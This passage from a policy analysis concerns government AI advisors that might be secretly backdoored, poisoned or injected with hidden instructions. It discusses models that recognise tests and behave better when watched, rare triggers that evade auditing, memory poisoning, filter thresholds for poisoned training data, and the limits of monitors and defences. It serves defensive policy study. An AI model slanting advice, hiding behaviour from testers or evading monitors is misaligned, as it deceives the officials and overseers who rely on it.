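A newer approach tries to read activations without knowing what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy, *V*, turns an activation *a* into a written description. The other, *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between

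*a* and *R*(*V*(*a*))

so the description has to carry much of the information that was in the activation. Investigators equipped with these descriptions did better than others at finding the fault in a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. That would suit a government which can inspect a vendor's weights but not its data. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other methods.

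A third technique compares a fine-tuned model with the version it came from. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does this for individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a model, and finds that it helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. This could help a department that has downloaded a fine-tuned model of uncertain origin, as long as the original is also available and has not been tampered with. If the attacker poisoned the original's pretraining data, the comparison might show nothing, because both versions would have the same slant.

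Subtle advice poses a problem for all of these methods. A reader commenting on the essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* gives the example of a model that thinks about advanced bioengineering while writing a cake recipe. The odd concept would be a clear warning. But a model comparing bids for a contract has good reason to think about the favoured supplier, its prices and its faults. The auditor needs to detect slightly too much weight on one consideration, and an honest model might reasonably give it the same weight.

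The companies have become more practical about what interpretability tools can do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which says the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

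Lindsey also explains why white-box methods are increasingly needed. Monitors have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Black-box auditing may therefore be getting weaker while white-box auditing is still unfinished.

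### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would act the same way in real use. Suppose an advisor slants a share *r* of its notes on some subject but writes honestly whenever it realises that someone is testing it, which happens in a share *s* of tests. Testers will then see a slant in only

(1 − *s*) × *r*

of their notes. If *r* is 20% and the advisor never recognises a test, 14 notes are enough for a 95% chance of getting at least one slanted one. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the testers need about 150, and they still have to notice the slant when it comes.

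Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this down. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR agreed with much of the assessment but thought that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

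An attacker can build awareness of testing into a model. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri a list of the conditions that activated their models' loyalty, and one was evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher probing the model.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a study of models that tend to reason about how they are being evaluated. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This seems to depend partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose, since it may ignore a warning that it treats as part of a game. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in use, so the tests were of some use for comparing models. But nobody had deliberately taught these models to hide anything,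 and a secretly loyal model would have a definite reason to behave better when watched.

Developers respond by making tests more realistic. Anthropic added measures against test awareness to the second version of Petri, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. OpenAI replays anonymised real conversations and lets a new model continue them, although flaws in the simulated parts can still reveal the test. Departments have an advantage because writing a policy note requires few simulated tools, and they have years of genuine files and requests to test with. An advisor given last year's consultation in the usual format may have little besides the dates to distinguish it from this year's.

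### One question in fifty

A department could also skip artificial tests and watch what its advisor recommends in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. Whether that works depends on how often the tampering operates. In the basic example, an honest advisor recommends 34% of measures and a tampered one recommends 55%. If the tampering touches only one question in 50, the overall share becomes

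0.98 × 34% + 0.02 × 55% ≈ 34.4%

The rule of thumb for comparing two groups implies that distinguishing 34.4% from 34.0% would require about 200,000 measures in each group. No department considers that many, and its ordinary workload would change by more than that difference from one year to the next.

If the testers know which subject to look at, the same tampering is easy to find. On that subject alone, the comparison is between 34% and 55%, and about 90 measures in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A department might wait years for 90 real measures, but testers could invent 90 in an afternoon and give them to both the suspect advisor and one they trust.

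The difference between 200,000 and 90 comes entirely from knowing which subject to test, just as Lamerton and Roger's testers made no progress until someone gave them a name. A department that didn't know the subject could divide its work into 50 subjects and test each. That would take 4,500 invented measures, which is feasible, but at a 5% false-alarm rate two or three unaffected subjects would look suspicious. The attacker's trigger might also be narrower than any of the 50 subjects. If it were a single supplier's name, for example, the effect would again be diluted in a test of procurement as a whole.

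OpenAI similarly says that some serious failures are too rare to appear in the routine traffic it monitors, so it gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to invent situations that might provoke them. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. Anthropic's blog reported in January 2026 that audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company *overtly*. Auditors recognise acts like these on sight, but a single slightly generous paragraph about a supplier would look innocent even to an auditor whose test had provoked it.

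### What an audit of the model cannot find

All of these methods examine a model at one moment. Lamerton and Roger define the loyalty they study as one installed before the model is deployed. But an official's advisor also includes its standing instructions, its stored memory and the files it retrieves, all of which can change after the audit.

An audit completed in January can't find an instruction in a consultation response that arrives in March, or a false memory added to the advisor when an official clicks a button on a website in April. Neither would change the weights the auditors approved. Testing the whole system as installed, with its real instructions and memory, would catch tampering already present, and repeating the test would catch some of what came later. Auditors can also estimate how vulnerable the advisor is by planting their own instructions and measuring how readily the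 model follows them, as the Gray Swan competitions do. To find out whether someone has already exploited the weakness, a department has to examine the files, the stored memories and the record of changes to the instructions.

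## Does tilted advice change what decision-makers do?

In experiments with members of the public, AI advice usually moves people part of the way towards whatever it recommends, even when the recommendation is bad for them. There is much less evidence on officials. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that secretly slanted the advice working officials received over weeks or months.

### Advisors with a hidden aim

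*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a compromised advisor. In it, 233 people considered hypothetical decisions either about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent, and rated them again.

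One agent tried to help the user, a second had a hidden aim of pushing a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

| Agent | Money: moved to a harmful option | Money: moved to the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
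| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

*The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful moves in money decisions: 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden aim.*

The hidden aim therefore raised harmful moves by about 30 percentage points in emotional decisions, and by 26 to 33 points in decisions about money, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. The psychological tactics added almost nothing to this effect. Among people deciding about money, 13.2% of those whose agent had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 28.9% of those whose agent also used the tactics. The tactics may therefore have made the agent easier to notice without making it more persuasive. This suggests an attacker could do well with a plain, businesslike advisor.

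Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. But they faced no real stakes, and the agents could answer their objections. A tampered summary can't answer an official's objections, and the official can open the source files.

### Taking advice into account and being steered by it

A much larger experiment shows that AI advice affects many kinds of decision, though nobody tampered with the advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included sharing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. People first said which way they were leaning, then had either no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with a model told to be more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with and flatter the user.

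Even the ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% expected the chats to push people further the way they were already leaning. The chats instead brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

This shows that people gave the advice some weight, but it doesn't show that a tampered advisor could steer them, because of what the experiment measured:

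gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

Suppose that without advice the two groups would choose 70 and 30 on a 100-point scale, a gap of 40. An honest advisor that told both groups something they had overlooked might bring them to 65 and 35, a gap of 30. A compromised advisor that pushed both groups up by 10 would bring them to 80 and 40. The gap would still be 40, so measuring it would not reveal the attack.

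The more sycophantic model narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't widen the gap compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the answers mostly outweighed the flattery. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary model made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. These results are mildly reassuring about advice slanted by emphasis, since the reader still sees facts on the other side, but less so about an advisor that leaves a fact out.

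To measure steering, researchers have to give similar people different advice and compare their final choices. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 employed adults in South Korea who chose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Each person divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, and could then revise their choices. Two GPT models had produced the recommendations from the same product information, and participants knew only that the advice came from an AI system.

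Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line, with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. The share of the difference in advice that reached people's decisions is then

pass-through = average final position with aggressive advice − average final position with conservative advice

On average, people moved their portfolios about 37% of the way towards the recommendation. After seeing the advice, 81% changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they went about half of the way. Multiplying these three numbers gives roughly 38%, so the average reflects both the people who ignored the advice and the caution of those who used it.

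Neither recommendation was absurd, so this is a fair model of an attacker who picks whichever defensible option suits them. The advice changed how much risk people took but made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk. Someone who checked only that ratio would have seen nothing wrong. A one-paragraph explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference either. This is weak evidence against Park's idea that language models gain influence by justifying what they propose, although a full briefing would be much longer.

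In the earlier example of an official approving measures, tampering added 21 bad recommendations for every 100 measures, and the official followed all of them. If only 37% of those extra recommendations changed the decision, there would be about 8 extra wrong approvals instead of 21. This conversion is rough, since dividing up a pension differs from saying yes or no, but most attackers would still want 8 extra wrong decisions in 100.

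### A second advisor

People often have more than one source of advice. In an online game described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played a city manager and made forecasts about municipal tasks. They made a first forecast, saw advice, and then made a final one. When the advice came from two AI sources, participants gave about one-third of the weight to their own first forecast.

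If the remaining weight is split evenly between the two sources, each counts for a third of the final forecast. The second AI then reduces the effect of tampering with the first, much as the independent reference figure did in the earlier weighted average.

A second source also forces the attacker to exaggerate more. Suppose the honest answer is 100, the participant's initial forecast is also 100, and the attacker wants a final forecast of 120. If the participant gives equal weight to their own forecast and a single tampered advisor's, the advisor has to recommend 140. If an honest second advisor recommends 100 and all three forecasts get equal weight, the tampered advisor has to recommend 160, which is easier to notice. Liu and Sinchaisri's theoretical model includes this kind of exaggeration. An advisor who can predict what a person's own AI assistant will say shifts its recommendation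 the other way to cancel out the assistant's effect. It can do this fully only if it knows whether the person will consult the assistant.

The experiment also shows why a department can't count on that consultation. In rounds where getting advice from the personal AI took an extra step, some participants didn't try and others tried but failed. The exact weights deserve little confidence because they come from 69 people playing a game. But participants averaged their sources instead of choosing one, which fits what psychologists have long observed with human advice.

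### People with strong opinions

Advice seems to move people less when they have already made up their minds. In an experiment published in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but a shift of that size would not change which candidate most people preferred.

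A minister's view of the opposition is probably about as fixed as a voter's view of Trump, but their view of safety standards for battery casings may be less fixed, more like a saver's view of eleven pension products. An effect measured with one company's model also may not hold for an advisor built on another's. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, made GPT substantially less so, and had mixed results with Gemini.

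### Civil servants and cadets

The best-known experiments on public-sector decisions are in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023). The researchers gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, but didn't find it, since people followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

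In a second experiment, people were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which the researchers call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made officials more careful.

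These results are reassuring about whether officials trust software more than people, but less so about slanted advice. An attacker could succeed even if officials trust an AI advisor only as much as a competent colleague. If officials do show selective adherence, an attacker would do best with a slant that confirms what the department already believes.

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who work directly with the public and have algorithmic tools to help them. Most often they combined the tool's output with their own judgement. Some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. But interviews depend on what people notice about themselves, and people who combine advice with their own judgement can still be influenced by it. The South Korean savers did this, and more than a third of the difference in advice still carried over into their decisions.

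In the most relevant later trial, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets training to be US Army officers had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong and was described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

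Kahn and colleagues estimate that even in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a picture guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3% of trials with wrong AI advice, against 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for differences such as age and practice scores. Across all trials in those rounds, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%.

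It isn't clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, had military training, and scored 77% in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, though practice scores did not predict who would be misled. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't separate distrust of the advice from confidence in one's first answer.

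The result is less reassuring if someone has tampered with the advisor. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when they didn't. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the system is sound, but a compromised advisor may also have an excellent test record. The experiment also covered only wrong advice that cadets could see. It didn't test whether they would notice when the advisor left something out, which is how the tampered summary of injury statistics would mislead an official.

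### Advice that agrees with the minister

An advisor that tells people what they want to hear may be harder to question. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests of whether chatbots do this, using prompts of the kind an official might write. In one, a policy analyst asked a chatbot to reply to emails from two politicians' offices before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One email, from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, expressed concern that weak rules would entrench big companies. The other, from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU, expressed concern that sweeping rules would burden small ones. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported.

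The chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and told Merz's office that it favoured caution, with medium confidence both times. The emails differed in both the names and the stated concerns, so the test can't show which caused the reversal. Similar changes sometimes made no difference, and in some answers the chatbot pointed out that the request assumed a particular conclusion.

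Another test changed only the named source of an argument for nuclear power. The chatbot rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Many people would instead find the argument more convincing if it came from an opponent of nuclear power. An attacker could exploit the chatbot's response to sources by putting a respected institute's name on a planted argument.

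These tests measured only what chatbots write, so they don't show what politicians then do. They matter for tampering mainly because a modest slant could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in an honest advisor's answers. An official who noticed the slant would probably attribute it to the wording of the question, and if it suited the minister, it might not be investigated at all.

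### Ana Montes

Governments have had secretly disloyal advisors before. Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her career at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, from 1985 until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. By then she was the agency's senior analyst on Cuba. The power to set policy stayed entirely with other officials.

The most obvious example of her possible influence is a 1998 Pentagon report to Congress, which she helped draft and which judged that Cuba posed no significant military threat to the United States. In 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, pointed to her role when he argued that the government had underestimated Cuba. But the report might well have reached the same judgement without her, because Cuba's armed forces had declined badly since Soviet support ended, and the CIA, the State Department's intelligence bureau and other agencies had also worked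 on it. Defense Secretary William Cohen sent the report to Congress with a letter listing his own concerns, including Cuban spying and Cuba's potential to make biological agents.

US policy mostly went against Havana during Ana Montes's career. Congress tightened the embargo in 1992, and again in 1996 after Cuban fighter jets shot down two civilian planes belonging to an exile group. Policy may have been harsher without her, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The Pentagon inspector general's 2005 review doesn't settle the matter, because it mainly examined how the department had tried to deter, detect and investigate her spying. The best-documented harm came from the secrets she passed on, including the identities of four undercover US intelligence officers.

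For AI advisors, the case suggests that a disloyal source can keep its position for 16 years and still fail to change a policy with strong political support. It also shows how hard it is to measure influence afterwards, even when investigators know who the disloyal advisor was.

### Curveball

The informant known as Curveball had a clearer effect on what decision-makers read. He was an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein, a motive his American readers hadn't known about.

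A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the failure and found in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence about mobile laboratories had come from Curveball. Largely because of his reports, US agencies went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying in October 2002 that it did. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Some CIA officers had serious doubts about him by then, but their doubts didn't reach Powell. The CIA didn't formally withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

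So one false source changed the official assessment and the public case for war. It is much less certain that he changed the decision. The case also relied on claims about nuclear and chemical weapons, which did not come from him. In July 2002, the head of British foreign intelligence reported that Washington now saw military action as inevitable, according to a leaked note of a Downing Street meeting. That was before the October assessment, although Curveball's reports had been circulating for two years. The commission was not authorized to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. Curveball probably made an existing policy easier to justify, and may have won over some undecided people.

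Montes argued against the political mood and had little visible effect, while Curveball told many in Washington what they already expected to hear. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these are consistent with selective adherence. Both sources were also eventually discovered, and a false source that nobody discovered could have had more influence than either.

### From one session to daily use

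Most of the experiments lasted a single session, and their participants had little at stake. Officials differ from these participants in ways that could make slanted advice affect them less or more.

Officials know their subjects, have colleagues to ask, and may have to defend a decision in public. The cadets' results suggest that training can help. High stakes also give people a reason to check the advice, although a minister with an hour to decide may have less time to check than someone playing a forecasting game.

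Repetition may work against them. Curveball's almost 100 reports probably looked like a large body of evidence, and an advisor that slants many notes in the same direction could have a similar effect. Suppose an official thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true, and treats each slanted note as weak evidence for it, 1.2 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. After ten notes, the odds are

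(0.3 / 0.7) × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 2.65

which is a probability of about 73%. If the official realised that all ten notes had the same origin and counted them as one, the probability would be only 34%. A single-session experiment would measure the effect of the first note and miss the accumulation.

A good record can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is especially worrying for backdoors, because a backdoored advisor would give sound advice for months before the occasion that mattered. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly changed their choices more after a chat than other people did. These frequent users may be better at getting useful answers, but there was no sign that they had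 learned to discount the advice.

Officials are using AI more habitually. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% said they let AI help shape their views, up from 17% in 2025. The EU's Joint Research Centre (2026) interviewed 31 people in eight public administrations and found that civil servants often experiment with commercial tools outside official channels. If that is typical, a department could not work out how many slanted answers an official had read.

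The laboratory results probably show the right direction of the effect but not a reliable estimate of its size. Officials very likely give some weight to advice that they choose to consult every day. But Choi's 37% could be too high for an experienced trade negotiator and too low for a new minister on a technical question.

### A trial with officials

The missing trial would give civil servants slanted advice on mock files over several weeks, in the software they normally use. Experiments in this setting are feasible, since staff at the Central Bank of Ireland have already run a pre-registered experiment on how generative AI affects performance on complex public-sector tasks (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*).

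Researchers would randomly give each official one of three advisors. One would lean towards approval on ten target files, another would lean towards rejection on the same files, and the third would be honest. All three would give sound advice on several dozen other files, so that officials could form a normal opinion of the tool. Officials could open the source documents with one click, and the software would record who did. Some of the slanted advice should contain a misleading argument and some should leave out an important fact, because people may be much better at catching one than the other.

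The main result would be the pass-through, adapted to yes-or-no decisions:

(approval rate with the first advisor − approval rate with the second) / (how often the first advisor recommends approval − how often the second does)

Suppose the first advisor recommends approval on 80% of target files and the second on 40%, and officials approve 60% of those files with the first advisor and 46% with the second. The approval rates differ by 14 points and the recommendation rates by 40, so the pass-through is 14 / 40, or 35%. Comparing both groups with the group with the honest advisor would show whether one of the two slants caused most of the 14-point difference.

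By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting that 14-point difference takes about 200 independent decisions in each group. One official's ten decisions are not independent, because some officials approve more often than others. If the correlation between them is 0.2, researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many decisions, or about 570 from 57 officials in each group. Three groups would need around 170 officials in total, which a large department could supply.

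Getting informed consent is difficult because officials who know that someone may have altered their advisor will check more than usual. The researchers could warn them only that some materials may contain errors, then explain everything afterwards. Mock files protect real policy but lower the stakes, though officials would probably take more care if they knew that their own managers would read the notes. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with mid- and late-career officers and studying teams as well as individuals. Both would make sense here, since the people who sign off decisions are usually older than 22 and rarely work alone.

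The records of who opened the source documents might be the most useful data. If the slant had no effect on officials who opened them, the problem would mostly be getting officials to open them. If it affected those officials nearly as much as it affected the others, telling people to check their sources would do little. And if pass-through was higher in the sixth week than in the first, the results of single-session experiments understate the risk.

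## Which safeguards protect the advice itself?

Governments' promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons are among their firmest commitments on AI, so they are a good test of how much a limit on AI's authority can protect. If those promises don't protect the AI's advice from tampering, a department's rule about who approves tenders probably doesn't either.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

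In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of this and later pledges. In May 2026, the Trump administration reaffirmed the US policy of keeping a human "in the loop" for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out.

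China's promise is narrower. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but their statement does not cover the information used to make that decision. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, calls the commitment much simpler and less expansive than the American text. After Xi met Donald Trump in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

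Arms-control writers think that promises about launching weapons miss much of the danger. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI in sensors, intelligence analysis and planning tools could give leaders "false confidence in the information" they act on. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adds that even an ordinary chatbot could shape an assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, says that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient, and lists data poisoning among the risks.

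The literal wording of the American, British and French promise covers advice, because it includes "informing". But it requires only that a human be involved, and an analyst who reads a tampered summary and passes it on to the president meets that requirement. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions and aren't discussing how to enforce the principle.

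Governments also don't intend to keep AI out of the advice. Chris McGuire, who suggested the American commitment while at the White House, told ChinaTalk that AI has to be "throughout" the nuclear command system because it will greatly improve early warning. According to Kimball, the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was already integral to the command's mission.

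Rules for conventional weapons have a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons but not software that ranks targets or proposes courses of action. Policymakers have paid less attention to that software because they assume it preserves human judgment.

### What limits on authority still do

An authority limit stops the AI system from carrying out the harmful act itself. Kimball wants AI that helps with early warning to be physically disconnected from launch authority. If someone tampered with such a system so that it reported a nonexistent attack, the false alarm could reach a president, but the system couldn't launch a missile even if nobody noticed the tampering.

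A limit also lets a person refuse the advice, if that person has enough time and a reason to doubt it. According to *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025), US policy may leave a president less than 20 minutes to respond to a warning. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Petrov was an advisor with no authority to launch anything, and he protected the advice because he had grounds other than the satellite report for judging the warning.

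In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a conceptual paper with no experiment, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that staff must also be able to reject the AI's output without halting their work. A department could apply this to a note on product standards by making sure the official can reject the AI's summary and still meet the deadline. The official would still need a reason to reject it, and that reason has to come from safeguards on the advice.

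### Securing training data and weights

Banerjee and Aarne's report for IAPS recommends regularly checking that the model in use is the one the developer approved. Software can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from all of a model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so comparing the hashes of the model in use and the approved model would expose a swap. It wouldn't expose poisoning that happened before approval, because the approved model would contain it too. The check also doesn't work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

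Banerjee and Aarne want users to have similar proof of which standing instructions an advisor is using. Such a check could have revealed the change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 even if no one had noticed its strange replies. But the check only confirms that the instructions match an approved version, so it does not protect against an owner who approves slanted ones.

For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for any change, and a record of where each text came from. These records would help investigators trace a bias after someone discovered it. But a complete record of a training run might include the model's weights before and after every step, which would take an enormous amount of storage. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

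Filters have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough to create a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply

287,000 / 0.001 = 287 million tokens

That is still only about 0.0003% of the training text. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Souly and colleagues' result for simple backdoors holds for a model hundreds of times larger than any they tested. Developers can check a filter by planting texts it should catch, but this reveals little about how well it catches unfamiliar kinds of poison.

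Departments that buy a model can control which version they use. Wei and Shu recommend contracts that let the customer stay on a fixed version and return to an earlier one. This stops a supplier from quietly changing the model between two briefings. However, an older model may be easier to fool with hidden instructions, as the 2026 test results suggest.

### Separating instructions from documents

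The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models may never have as complete a defence against planted instructions as databases now have.

Developers can train a model to tell instructions from documents more reliably. One method marks the user's request with reserved tokens and trains the model to follow only the marked text. Another builds each passage's level of authority into the numbers that represent it inside the model. As *ResumeShield* (2026) notes, a team that rents a model can't alter it in these ways. The team can put markers around documents and tell the model not to obey the text inside, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such markers do not create a hard security boundary.

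These defences can also damage the advice. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that models often resist planted instructions by ignoring part of the document. In one test, a model has to list the universities in a text. The researchers have inserted a question into the text, asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the inserted text answers "California". A model that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, while one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

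The researchers measured "security", the share of cases in which the model does not obey the inserted text, and "fidelity", the share in which it does not ignore the text. They tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences on 1,168 examples, and none scored highly on both. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. A defence called SecAlign raised the model's security to 99.3% but cut its fidelity to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, with no added defence, had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity.

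This matters for policy advice because official files are full of sentences that resemble instructions, such as demands on the government in consultation responses and obligations quoted in legal texts. A defence that drops such sentences could give the official the same kind of incomplete summary that an attacker wants. The test may exaggerate this problem, since a good summary might omit a stray question about Stanford. It may also overstate security, because it used attacks fixed in advance and a real attacker could adapt.

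Hermon and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on what each type of failure costs. Suppose a share *a* of the instruction-like passages in a department's files are attacks. Let *H* be the cost of obeying an attack and *D* the cost of dropping an honest passage. By the Llama figures, SecAlign prevents the model from obeying in 51.5% of cases and makes it drop the passage in an extra 25.5%. It is worth using if

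*a* × 0.515 × *H* > (1 − *a*) × 0.255 × *D*

If one such passage in 100 is an attack, the defence is worth using only if obeying an attack does at least about 49 times as much harm as losing an honest passage. A department might reasonably use it on submissions from companies with a stake in the decision, but not on its own statisticians' reports. Letting models reason for longer gave a better trade-off. At the highest setting in the main comparison, it raised security by 12.6 points on average and lowered fidelity by only 0.9.

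A department can also restrict what each document can influence. One model could read each consultation response separately and record the respondent's position and figures on a fixed form, and a second model could write the summary from those forms. A hidden instruction might corrupt the form for its own document, but it couldn't make the second model ignore the other responses. However, the summary would lose any argument that didn't fit the form. The Record reports a similar trade-off for AI agents, where one proposed fix would "massively limit" what they could do, as the person who proposed it admitted. The form also wouldn't stop a false injury rate from reaching the summary.

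### Inspecting what the assistant remembers

Memory poisoning is easier to check for than a backdoor because people can read an assistant's stored memories. According to The Decoder, Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking, regularly review what the assistant has saved, and delete anything suspicious. The links Microsoft found carry the prompt in the web address, so a department could also have its email software look for them.

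Reviewing the assistant's saved memories takes a few minutes, but it depends on the official recognising a planted one. An entry such as "Prefers figures from this trade association" could pass for something the assistant learned in an earlier conversation. Recording when and how each memory was added would help, because the official could see that the planted entry came from a web link. For sensitive work, a department could turn memory off, though staff would then have to explain the background each time.

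### Showing sources and keeping human judgment independent

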